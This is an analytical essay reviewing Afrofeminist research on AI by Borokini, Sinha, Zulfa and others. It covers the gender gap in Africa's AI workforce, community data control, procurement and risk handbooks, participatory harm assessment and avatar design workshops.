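In *Pivots, Perseverances & Pleasures*, Borokini and colleagues discuss the shortage of African women in AI jobs. They cite a 2021 CIPIT survey of 160 companies in 21 countries, in which women made up 29 per cent of Africa's AI workforce. The World Economic Forum's global figure for data and AI jobs that year was about 32 per cent.

The three-point difference means little, because the figures depend heavily on which jobs the researchers count. In 2018 the World Economic Forum found that only 22 per cent of AI professionals were women. Borokini and colleagues say that a 2020 report by the company Element AI supports the 32 per cent figure, but that report gives a global share of about 15 per cent. Women are a minority in AI both in Africa and worldwide, but we can't conclude from these figures that Africa's gap is larger. The figures also predate the generative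 AI boom that began in late 2022, so the workforce may look different now.

To find out why the gap exists, Borokini and colleagues held in-depth interviews with eleven women in Nigeria, Ghana, Cameroon, Tunisia, Rwanda, Kenya, Tanzania and Mauritius. They used purposive sampling, deliberately choosing women of African origin who worked with AI in different fields, and found them through peer networks, civil society groups and public organisations. They transcribed the recordings, coded the passages relevant to the study's questions, and grouped those passages into themes.

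Few of the women took a direct route into AI. One moved from digital media and design into cybersecurity and then AI. A Nigerian came across the field, decided to try it and taught herself online. A Tanzanian lecturer discovered data science in 2016 at a summer school in Uganda, where only three of the participants from her university were women. A Cameroonian went from mathematics and software engineering to a master's degree in machine intelligence in Ghana. Eight of the eleven had learned AI through some mix of courses, internships, workshops and boot camps.

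The women interviewed said their work in AI had brought them grants, better jobs, places on doctoral programmes and friendships with other women in the field. Automation also saved them time, which some spent with their families. One had built an app that matched food suppliers with buyers, and another worked on Khaya, a translation app for Ghanaian languages. Because these women had found a way into AI and stayed, we can learn less from the interviews about those who left or never got in.

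The barriers specific to women began with housework and childcare. One interviewee had sometimes cooked during work meetings, and an academic had turned down university-funded trips because she had young children. A woman who takes maternity leave may return to find that the technology has advanced. Employers, meanwhile, assumed that single women had time for extra work.

At work, others doubted the women's competence. A Tanzanian woman said people assumed a developer had written her code for her, and that examiners were harder on her students because their supervisor was a woman. Some companies appointed female co-founders only for publicity. An entrepreneur in Rwanda estimated that women receive about three per cent of the funding for technology companies, but Borokini and colleagues don't check her figure.

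Men face many of the other barriers too. African researchers often have to collect data by hand because nobody has published a dataset, and they also contend with unreliable electricity, slow internet, expensive equipment and outdated university courses. Banks and public institutions prefer to buy foreign software. Visas are hard to get, both within Africa and beyond it, and French speakers may have to study in English. In their conclusion, Borokini and colleagues list funding as a shared barrier, but if the Rwandan entrepreneur is even roughly right, women have much more trouble getting it. The team interviewed no men, so its distinction between shared barriers and those specific to women is based on what the women had noticed.

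The proposed remedies differ in whether they try to change women or the conditions around them. Many interviewees said women first needed to be more confident and assertive. But the entrepreneur in Rwanda had seen fathers and husbands hold back women who had gone through coding programmes, and she wanted to educate the men. Borokini and colleagues recommend mentoring and internships, but also grants, new curricula, hiring quotas and women on hiring committees. These last four are more promising, because confidence won't help a woman who has no childcare or whose employer wants her only for show.

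Borokini and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small. They planned for 28 participants across eleven interviews and two focus groups, but the focus groups did not take place. They reached nobody in Southern Africa. They also say they based the sample size on saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. That is hard to reconcile with a plan that already specified eleven interviews and a shortfall caused by recruitment problems. The interviews are good evidence that these barriers exist, but they can't show how common each one is.

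### Would more women make AI fairer?

Borokini and colleagues conclude that there is "a direct connection" between the low number of women in AI and algorithms that treat men as the standard. Their interviewees gave reasons to expect this connection. A Ghanaian woman said that men who make decisions alone sometimes forget other sides of a problem. Another interviewee thought that some products would occur only to women, because of their experiences. A woman on the team might well notice that hardly anyone in the test photographs looks like her.

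But interviews about careers cannot show that this makes the finished product fairer. To test that, researchers would need to give teams with different numbers of women the same task and data, and compare how often their programs fail women.

The British police case also suggests that noticing a bias is sometimes not enough. The laboratory had measured the problem and the police chiefs knew about it, yet they gave up a partial remedy. A woman working for the manufacturer could have improved the program but would not have controlled the threshold. Some of the women in the Pollicy study struggled even to be heard in meetings. Hiring more African women would be fair in itself, but to make AI fairer they would also need the authority to delay or stop a product.

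One African woman also cannot speak for all the others. An engineer with a master's degree may have little idea what a Somali woman in Nairobi fears from a police camera. A company that takes intersectionality seriously would have to diversify its staff and also consult the people its product affects.

### More data, or less?

The Pollicy authors want more data on African women but object to the way companies and governments extract it. Bobina (2024) takes both positions in *Unlocking the power in gender data*. Bobina, who also co-wrote *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*, held twelve interviews and four focus groups in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, where separate figures for women and men were still scarce. Bobina wants data that take account of the social norms and inequalities behind the figures, but also raises concerns about who pays for the research and how its questions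 portray women. All four countries have data protection laws but enforce them weakly. The laws mostly cover information that identifies a person, so a company may be fairly free to use anonymised or pooled data.

The two wishes are compatible if women can decide what to share and how others may use it. Masakhane comes close to this with language data, because its members choose the texts and belong to the communities that should benefit.

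To find out whether British police facial recognition software was fair to Black women, the National Physical Laboratory used a database that included about 30,000 custody photographs of them. The 401 volunteers in the test had given informed consent, but people in custody have little choice about having their picture taken. A smaller database would have intruded on fewer people but made the test less realistic.

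Individual consent doesn't protect everyone a dataset affects, even if everyone in it volunteered. A woman who donates her photograph may help improve a system that police later use to find other women, who never consented. This is a reason to give communities, as well as individuals, some control over data.

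## What would Afrofeminist principles change in design, governance and evaluation?

Besides community control of data, Borokini and colleagues want technology companies to practise gender-by-design, which means building women's needs and safety into a product from the start (*Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries*). On a social media platform, for example, women should be able to choose what they see and whom they deal with. They also need a good way to report abusers to the platform, because African states generally enforce online safety laws poorly.

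The most specific proposal is a mute button, for cases where blocking someone "could be unsafe". Borokini and colleagues don't explain the danger, but on many platforms a man can work out that a woman has blocked him, and if he is her husband or lives nearby he may punish her for it. Muting hides his messages without alerting him, but he can still read her posts, and she may miss a threat she needed to see. A safe product would offer both options and tell her what the other person will notice in each case.

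Twitter had let users mute each other since 2014, so the reasoning behind the feature is more useful than the feature itself. A designer who thinks of abusers as strangers will regard blocking as the stronger protection, and may not realise that it can expose a woman to an abuser she knows.

Borokini and colleagues also want companies to question what data a product needs and how much. Sinha and Zulfa apply a similar idea to digital identity cards in *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data*. They suggest that the proof a person must give should depend on the risk of the service. Someone might show only her age range for a low-risk service, and identify herself exactly only for a high-risk one.

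Collecting less data isn't always better for women, however. A lender that doesn't know which of its customers are women can't check whether it treats them fairly. A lender could store customers' gender separately from the data it uses for scoring and use it only for audits.

### Procurement, redress and the CARE principles

Sinha and Zulfa think AI may have spread furthest in Africa through the public sector, in biometric identity cards, passports and facial recognition. What governments buy therefore matters a great deal. Borokini and colleagues want transparency and accountability before, during and after each purchase, under guidelines that let the public comment. They also want governments to create ways for people to seek redress when AI harms them.

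These proposals are sensible but general. Borokini and colleagues don't say what should happen if the public objects to a system, so a ministry could publish a notice, receive a hundred objections and sign the contract anyway. They also don't say how much a supplier or security service may keep secret, or who would hear a complaint.

They are more definite about community control, which they model on the CARE principles for Indigenous data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A community should benefit from data about its people, land and resources, and decide how others use that data. Those who use it must answer to the community and put its welfare first. The CARE principles grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana.

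Borokini and colleagues illustrate this kind of stewardship with the Whanganui River in New Zealand. The Whanganui iwi, a Māori people, regard the river as an ancestor, and they campaigned for its recognition as a legal person after settlers and industry polluted it. The river now has two guardians, one from the Crown and one from the iwi. New Zealand's parliament created this arrangement by statute in 2017, though Borokini and colleagues credit a court.

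Data are easy to copy, unlike a river, which stays in one place and to which one people has a long-standing claim. African women also belong to thousands of communities, some of which men control. Borokini (2026), in *Coming to the End of a Norm*, writes that as a feminist Nigerian lawyer she is "extremely unimpressed" by the use of traditional law and custom to deny women their constitutional rights. If a village council decided who could use women's health records, the women might exchange control by a company for control by local men. The CARE principles would protect them only if women had real power within the body that exercised authority over the data.

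Sinha and Zulfa have a wider aim, which they call data justice. They regard data as a social resource and object that a few companies and governments have taken control of it. They suggest arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it came from. They also favour a "semi-commons", which would share out value at every stage from collection to sale, because they think complete community ownership could lead to waste. They don't explain how to calculate each person's share, which would be hard for a model trained on data from millions of people.

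### Defining harm with the people it affects

Evaluators usually check a system against a list of possible harms, and Sinha and Zulfa want the people affected to help write that list. They illustrate their method with platform workers, including people who earn money from YouTube or TikTok videos. These creators must accept a contract that fixes their pay per view, and African creators earn much less than those in richer regions.

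Suppose a regulator in Uganda wants to know how a video platform harms the women who work on it. Officials would reach the women through channels such as WhatsApp groups, radio and women's organisations, and would try to include some who had quit the platform. They would then hold a dialogue in which both sides learn. The officials might explain how the platform ranks videos, and the women might describe what happens to their income when a video stops appearing in searches.

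Together they would draw out "generative themes", a term the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire used for the concerns that matter most to people in their lives. Low pay, abusive comments and hidden videos might be three of them. The group would also note which identities go with each theme. Low pay may affect every Ugandan creator, while abuse falls mostly on women and the platform hides the videos of lesbian women most often. The group would use these themes to classify the harms and decide whether one should take priority or all should count equally. It would then go back to the creators and repeat the process, which Sinha and Zulfa say needs plenty of time.

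The method can reveal harms that an auditor would not have thought to test for. If several women say their videos do worse in Luganda than in English, an auditor can post matched videos in both languages and compare how many people see them. The dialogue alone can't show how common the problem is or whether the software caused it.

Who runs the dialogue also matters. Ugandan law punishes homosexual acts with life imprisonment, so few lesbian creators would feel safe describing their work to an official. A group they already trust would have to speak to them and pass on only what they agreed to share.

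Sinha and Zulfa next want a risk and impact assessment that includes feminist principles among its measures. Assessors would examine a system before its release, afterwards and at regular intervals. Engineers, social scientists, civil society, journalists and users would help them weigh its benefits against its burdens. Public feedback would influence whether the government adopted the system. Most governments lack the skills and institutional support for this, so Sinha and Zulfa propose a commission to guide assessments and a body to set standards. They don't explain how assessors would score a system against feminist principles.

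They also treat trust as a condition for adopting AI. They want companies and governments to earn it by disclosing every likely use of a person's data and providing human oversight where a decision could seriously affect her. They accept that even developers can't fully explain some systems, and mention reliability, meaning very few errors, as a substitute. A low error rate would reassure women only if the evaluator counted errors for women separately.

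### The 2023 handbook

*Towards Afro-feminist AI*, a later handbook for policymakers by Sinha and Zulfa, turns some of these ideas into rules. It matches the response to the likelihood and severity of harm. Borokini is not credited in it.

| Likelihood of harm | Severity of harm | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Predicting crime from incomplete data | Ban the system until its makers fix the underlying problems |
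| Low | High | Forecasting floods from good data | Have the state assess its effect on human rights |
| High | Low | Managing traffic | Provide strong redress, with compensation even for one person |
| Low | Low | A well-planned system that doesn't directly affect rights | Regulate lightly and rely on industry codes |

Sinha and Zulfa say a system should not go into use if nobody can reasonably estimate the likelihood or severity of harm. This rule would stop a government from treating ignorance as evidence of safety. But the handbook doesn't define "high" or "low", so a regulator under pressure from a ministry could move a system into a more convenient risk category.

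The handbook still leaves regulators much discretion, for example over credit scoring. It lists credit rating by the state, along with predictive policing, as a candidate for a ban when the data is incomplete. Elsewhere it rates credit scoring as high on both measures but suggests compulsory pilot projects, limits on the data lenders may use, and a committee to certify how they prepare it. A regulator could combine the two approaches by banning each scoring system until it passed a pilot, but would have to decide what counts as a pass.

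The handbook's most practical idea is "retrospective adequation": when a system's reasoning is opaque, its operator must give a human supervisor enough information about the model and the data to assess the case independently. A regulator could test this by giving supervisors a sample of refused loan applications and checking whether they could justify or overturn each refusal.

Sinha and Zulfa also recommend an equality duty for policing and financial services, which would require public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. As they describe it, the duty binds public bodies, so a legislature would have to extend it to cover private lenders. It also requires authorities only to consider discrimination, which they can do carefully and still fail to prevent it.

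The handbook goes further on procurement than *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries*. It recommends including people from the community the system will serve on procurement teams, and budgeting to train women and other marginalised groups to evaluate the system. It also calls for gender impact assessments, in which officials define the problem, study the context, compare options and make recommendations. Sinha and Zulfa want officials to consider overlapping disadvantages and repeat the assessments throughout design and adoption.

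### Avatars

Borokini has brought a similar approach to her doctoral research on avatars, a term she uses broadly enough to include selfies. In *Afrofeminist Ethics Concerns in the Design and Use of Avatars*, she asks how African women perceive avatars and what they can do with them, how designers' values enter avatars, and what an Afrofeminist legal and ethical framework would look like. For instance, if a platform offered twenty straight hairstyles and one Afro, its designers would have limited how a Nigerian woman could present herself.

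Borokini planned to use participatory methods to develop a framework or tool for designing and using avatars ethically. These methods included speculative design, in which people imagine or make future products to discuss the values behind them. In *Fantasy Legal Exhibitions*, her account of a 2023 workshop, she describes looking for "avatar law" in norms, cultures and practices as well as in statutes, and proposes an exhibition of avatars that African women make as self-portraits.

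In June 2024 Borokini ran a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in Bristol. According to Watershed's *Afrofeminist Ethics Concerns in the Design and Use of Avatars* (2024), anyone could attend, but she particularly invited African women living in the UK and people involved in design, from animators to lawmakers. The programme began with what participants thought an avatar was and how they used one. They would then spend up to half an hour making their own before discussing the results and what an ideal avatar would be. Making an avatar first gives people something specific to criticise, such as a missing skin tone.

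Borokini presented findings from her first study in the Netherlands in January 2025. In *Presenting My Work in Europe*, she says that everyone she engaged with, whatever their nationality, race or gender, identified with the word "minor" as a feeling of "relentless isolation". She says her research has become more "ecumenical". The finding complicates an approach that starts from what is distinctive about African women's lives, though she doesn't say how many people took part. The same feeling can also have different causes, and a platform that made everyone feel isolated might still serve Black women worst.

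Her May 2026 reflection questions a kind of restraint that many people would call inclusive. During a workshop discussion of white people using Black avatars in virtual reality, a white participant said she opposed designing them because she had no experience of being Black. She compared this to a sale of black and white vagina-shaped cakes, where the black ones went unsold because nobody felt comfortable buying them. Borokini thinks such restraint can do harm when values meant to protect minorities "harden into inflexibility".

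In a second example from her own work, Borokini describes asking a white filmmaker to join a project on Africans in Nottingham. Participants would visit museums and libraries, compare their own photographs with the way these institutions represent people, and design avatars. The filmmaker worried about taking the job from a Black colleague. Borokini tried to explain why she didn't think this mattered, but the filmmaker eventually stopped replying. Borokini had been in Britain for less than four years, did not have a large network there, and had not been thinking about race when she chose the filmmaker.

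These are two anecdotes, and Borokini's friends suspected the filmmaker just didn't want the job. There are also good reasons to object to some white users of Black avatars, such as those who adopt them to mock or deceive. But if the filmmaker was sincere, both women relied on their own idea of what would be respectful to Black people, and the filmmaker did so even after Borokini tried to reassure her. If designers did the same, Black users could have fewer avatars to choose from. Participation might prevent this if designers keep asking and don't treat one workshop's answer as a permanent rule.

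### Who pays, who speaks and who decides?

Sinha and Zulfa acknowledge in the handbook that participation often isn't genuine. People may have little choice about joining or leaving, the cost and time exclude some, and organisers rarely act on what participants say. Borokini's Bristol workshop took place on a Monday from 11 am to 1.30 pm, and the announcement listed refreshments and laptops but no payment. That is normal for a small doctoral project, but many women could not have left work or children to attend. A government that wanted market traders to spend several days defining harm would have to replace their earnings.

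If the developer pays the participants, it may choose people unlikely to cause trouble. It would be better to charge the developer and let an independent body select and pay the participants. Neither Borokini and colleagues nor Sinha and Zulfa propose this, and small African start-ups might struggle to afford it.

Borokini and colleagues tell developers to speak to women and to the civil society groups that work with them. These groups know a great deal and are easy to find, but they mostly represent women who are already organised. A written questionnaire would also exclude about two in five adult women in sub-Saharan Africa, where Sinha and Zulfa put women's literacy at 58.8 per cent in 2019.

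Sinha and Zulfa also give no rule for settling disagreements. On the video platform, women who receive abuse may want stricter moderation, while lesbian creators fear that it will remove more of their posts. A vote would favour the larger group. The handbook's severity test could help, because it lets a grave harm to a few people outweigh a mild one to many, but participants would still have to agree on which harms are grave. At the least, the organisers should publish minority objections and explain why they overruled them.

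A regulator could measure some of this fairly easily. It could count the types of data an app collects, compare error rates for women and men in each language, time responses to complaints, and check how many of participants' recommendations the developer adopted. Dignity and trust are harder to measure, and a developer could raise its count of adopted recommendations by accepting only trivial ones.

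In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African AI safety institute and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. These tests would help a regulator compare products, but would not show whether users had agreed to provide the data.

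### Africa as a source of ideas

Other African work from 2025 reaches similar principles by a different route. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025), in *African Data Ethics*, analysed 50 documents on African philosophy, technology and ethics and derived six principles:

- challenge power asymmetries
- assert data self-determination
- invest in local data institutions and infrastructure
- use communalist practices
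- centre communities on the margins
- uphold the common good

Most of this also appears in Pollicy's reports, including the warning that African authorities can abuse power too. Barrett and colleagues place more weight on material redress for people harmed by data practices. They also draw on African thought beyond Ubuntu, such as the Yoruba idea of *iwa*, or moral character, but women are not their main subject. They acknowledge that they work at American institutions, and the first author, a Jamaican-American who did the coding, warns that she may perpetuate misconceptions about African perspectives.

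At a webinar in November 2025, Ololade Faniyi questioned the habit of bringing Africa into AI ethics mainly as a place where harm happens. According to the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), Faniyi argued that global approaches to AI governance rest on assumptions about value, progress and universality that exclude African visions of technology. On this view, harm to Africans is evidence that those assumptions are inadequate, and African feminism is a way to rethink AI governance everywhere rather than one more viewpoint to include.

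Irene Mwendwa, a co-author of an earlier Pollicy report on online abuse, supported this with examples of African women organising, building communities and keeping digital archives. The two speakers did not offer a detailed plan, and they resisted the expectation that Africa must produce neat alternatives to systems it did not design.

The argument exposes a gap in Sinha and Zulfa's method. If officials ask people only about harm, they will hear about harm, and those people may never get to say what they would like to build. *Encoded Biases & Future Imaginaries* makes some room for such ideas by describing how Anifa Mvuemba, a designer from the Democratic Republic of Congo, used a virtual fashion show with 3D models to draw attention to the extraction of the country's resources. Borokini's avatar workshop goes further by having participants make something. But a regulator who must approve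 or reject a system next month needs criteria. Refusing to supply a blueprint may be fair, but it leaves other people to write those criteria.

### Has anyone adopted the proposals?

Borokini's work has little documented uptake, and no known law, government policy or company standard cites it. An online catalogue of media research lists the 2022 paper by Borokini and colleagues, but the listing does not show that anyone acted on it.

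Horizon CDT's *Tech & Democracy interviews Favour Borokini* (2023) reports that the non-profit All Tech Is Human chose Borokini as one of 41 people from 18 countries to interview for its annual report. She also contributed a chapter on gendered chatbots in Nigerian banking to the academic book *Responsible AI in Africa*. In it she asks designers to consider the values they build in, according to Horizon CDT's *CDT student publishes chapter in Responsible AI in Africa* (2023).

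Proposals similar to those Borokini and her co-authors made in 2022 have continued to appear. *Women experience privacy differently* (Omotubora, Sennaike and colleagues, 2026) introduces a toolkit called Gender Equality and Inclusion by Design, which grew out of a project on privacy and AI in education. CIPIT recommends gender-responsive impact assessments and participation in preparing data. Feminist researchers elsewhere had been making related arguments for years, so the resemblance is not evidence of Borokini's influence.
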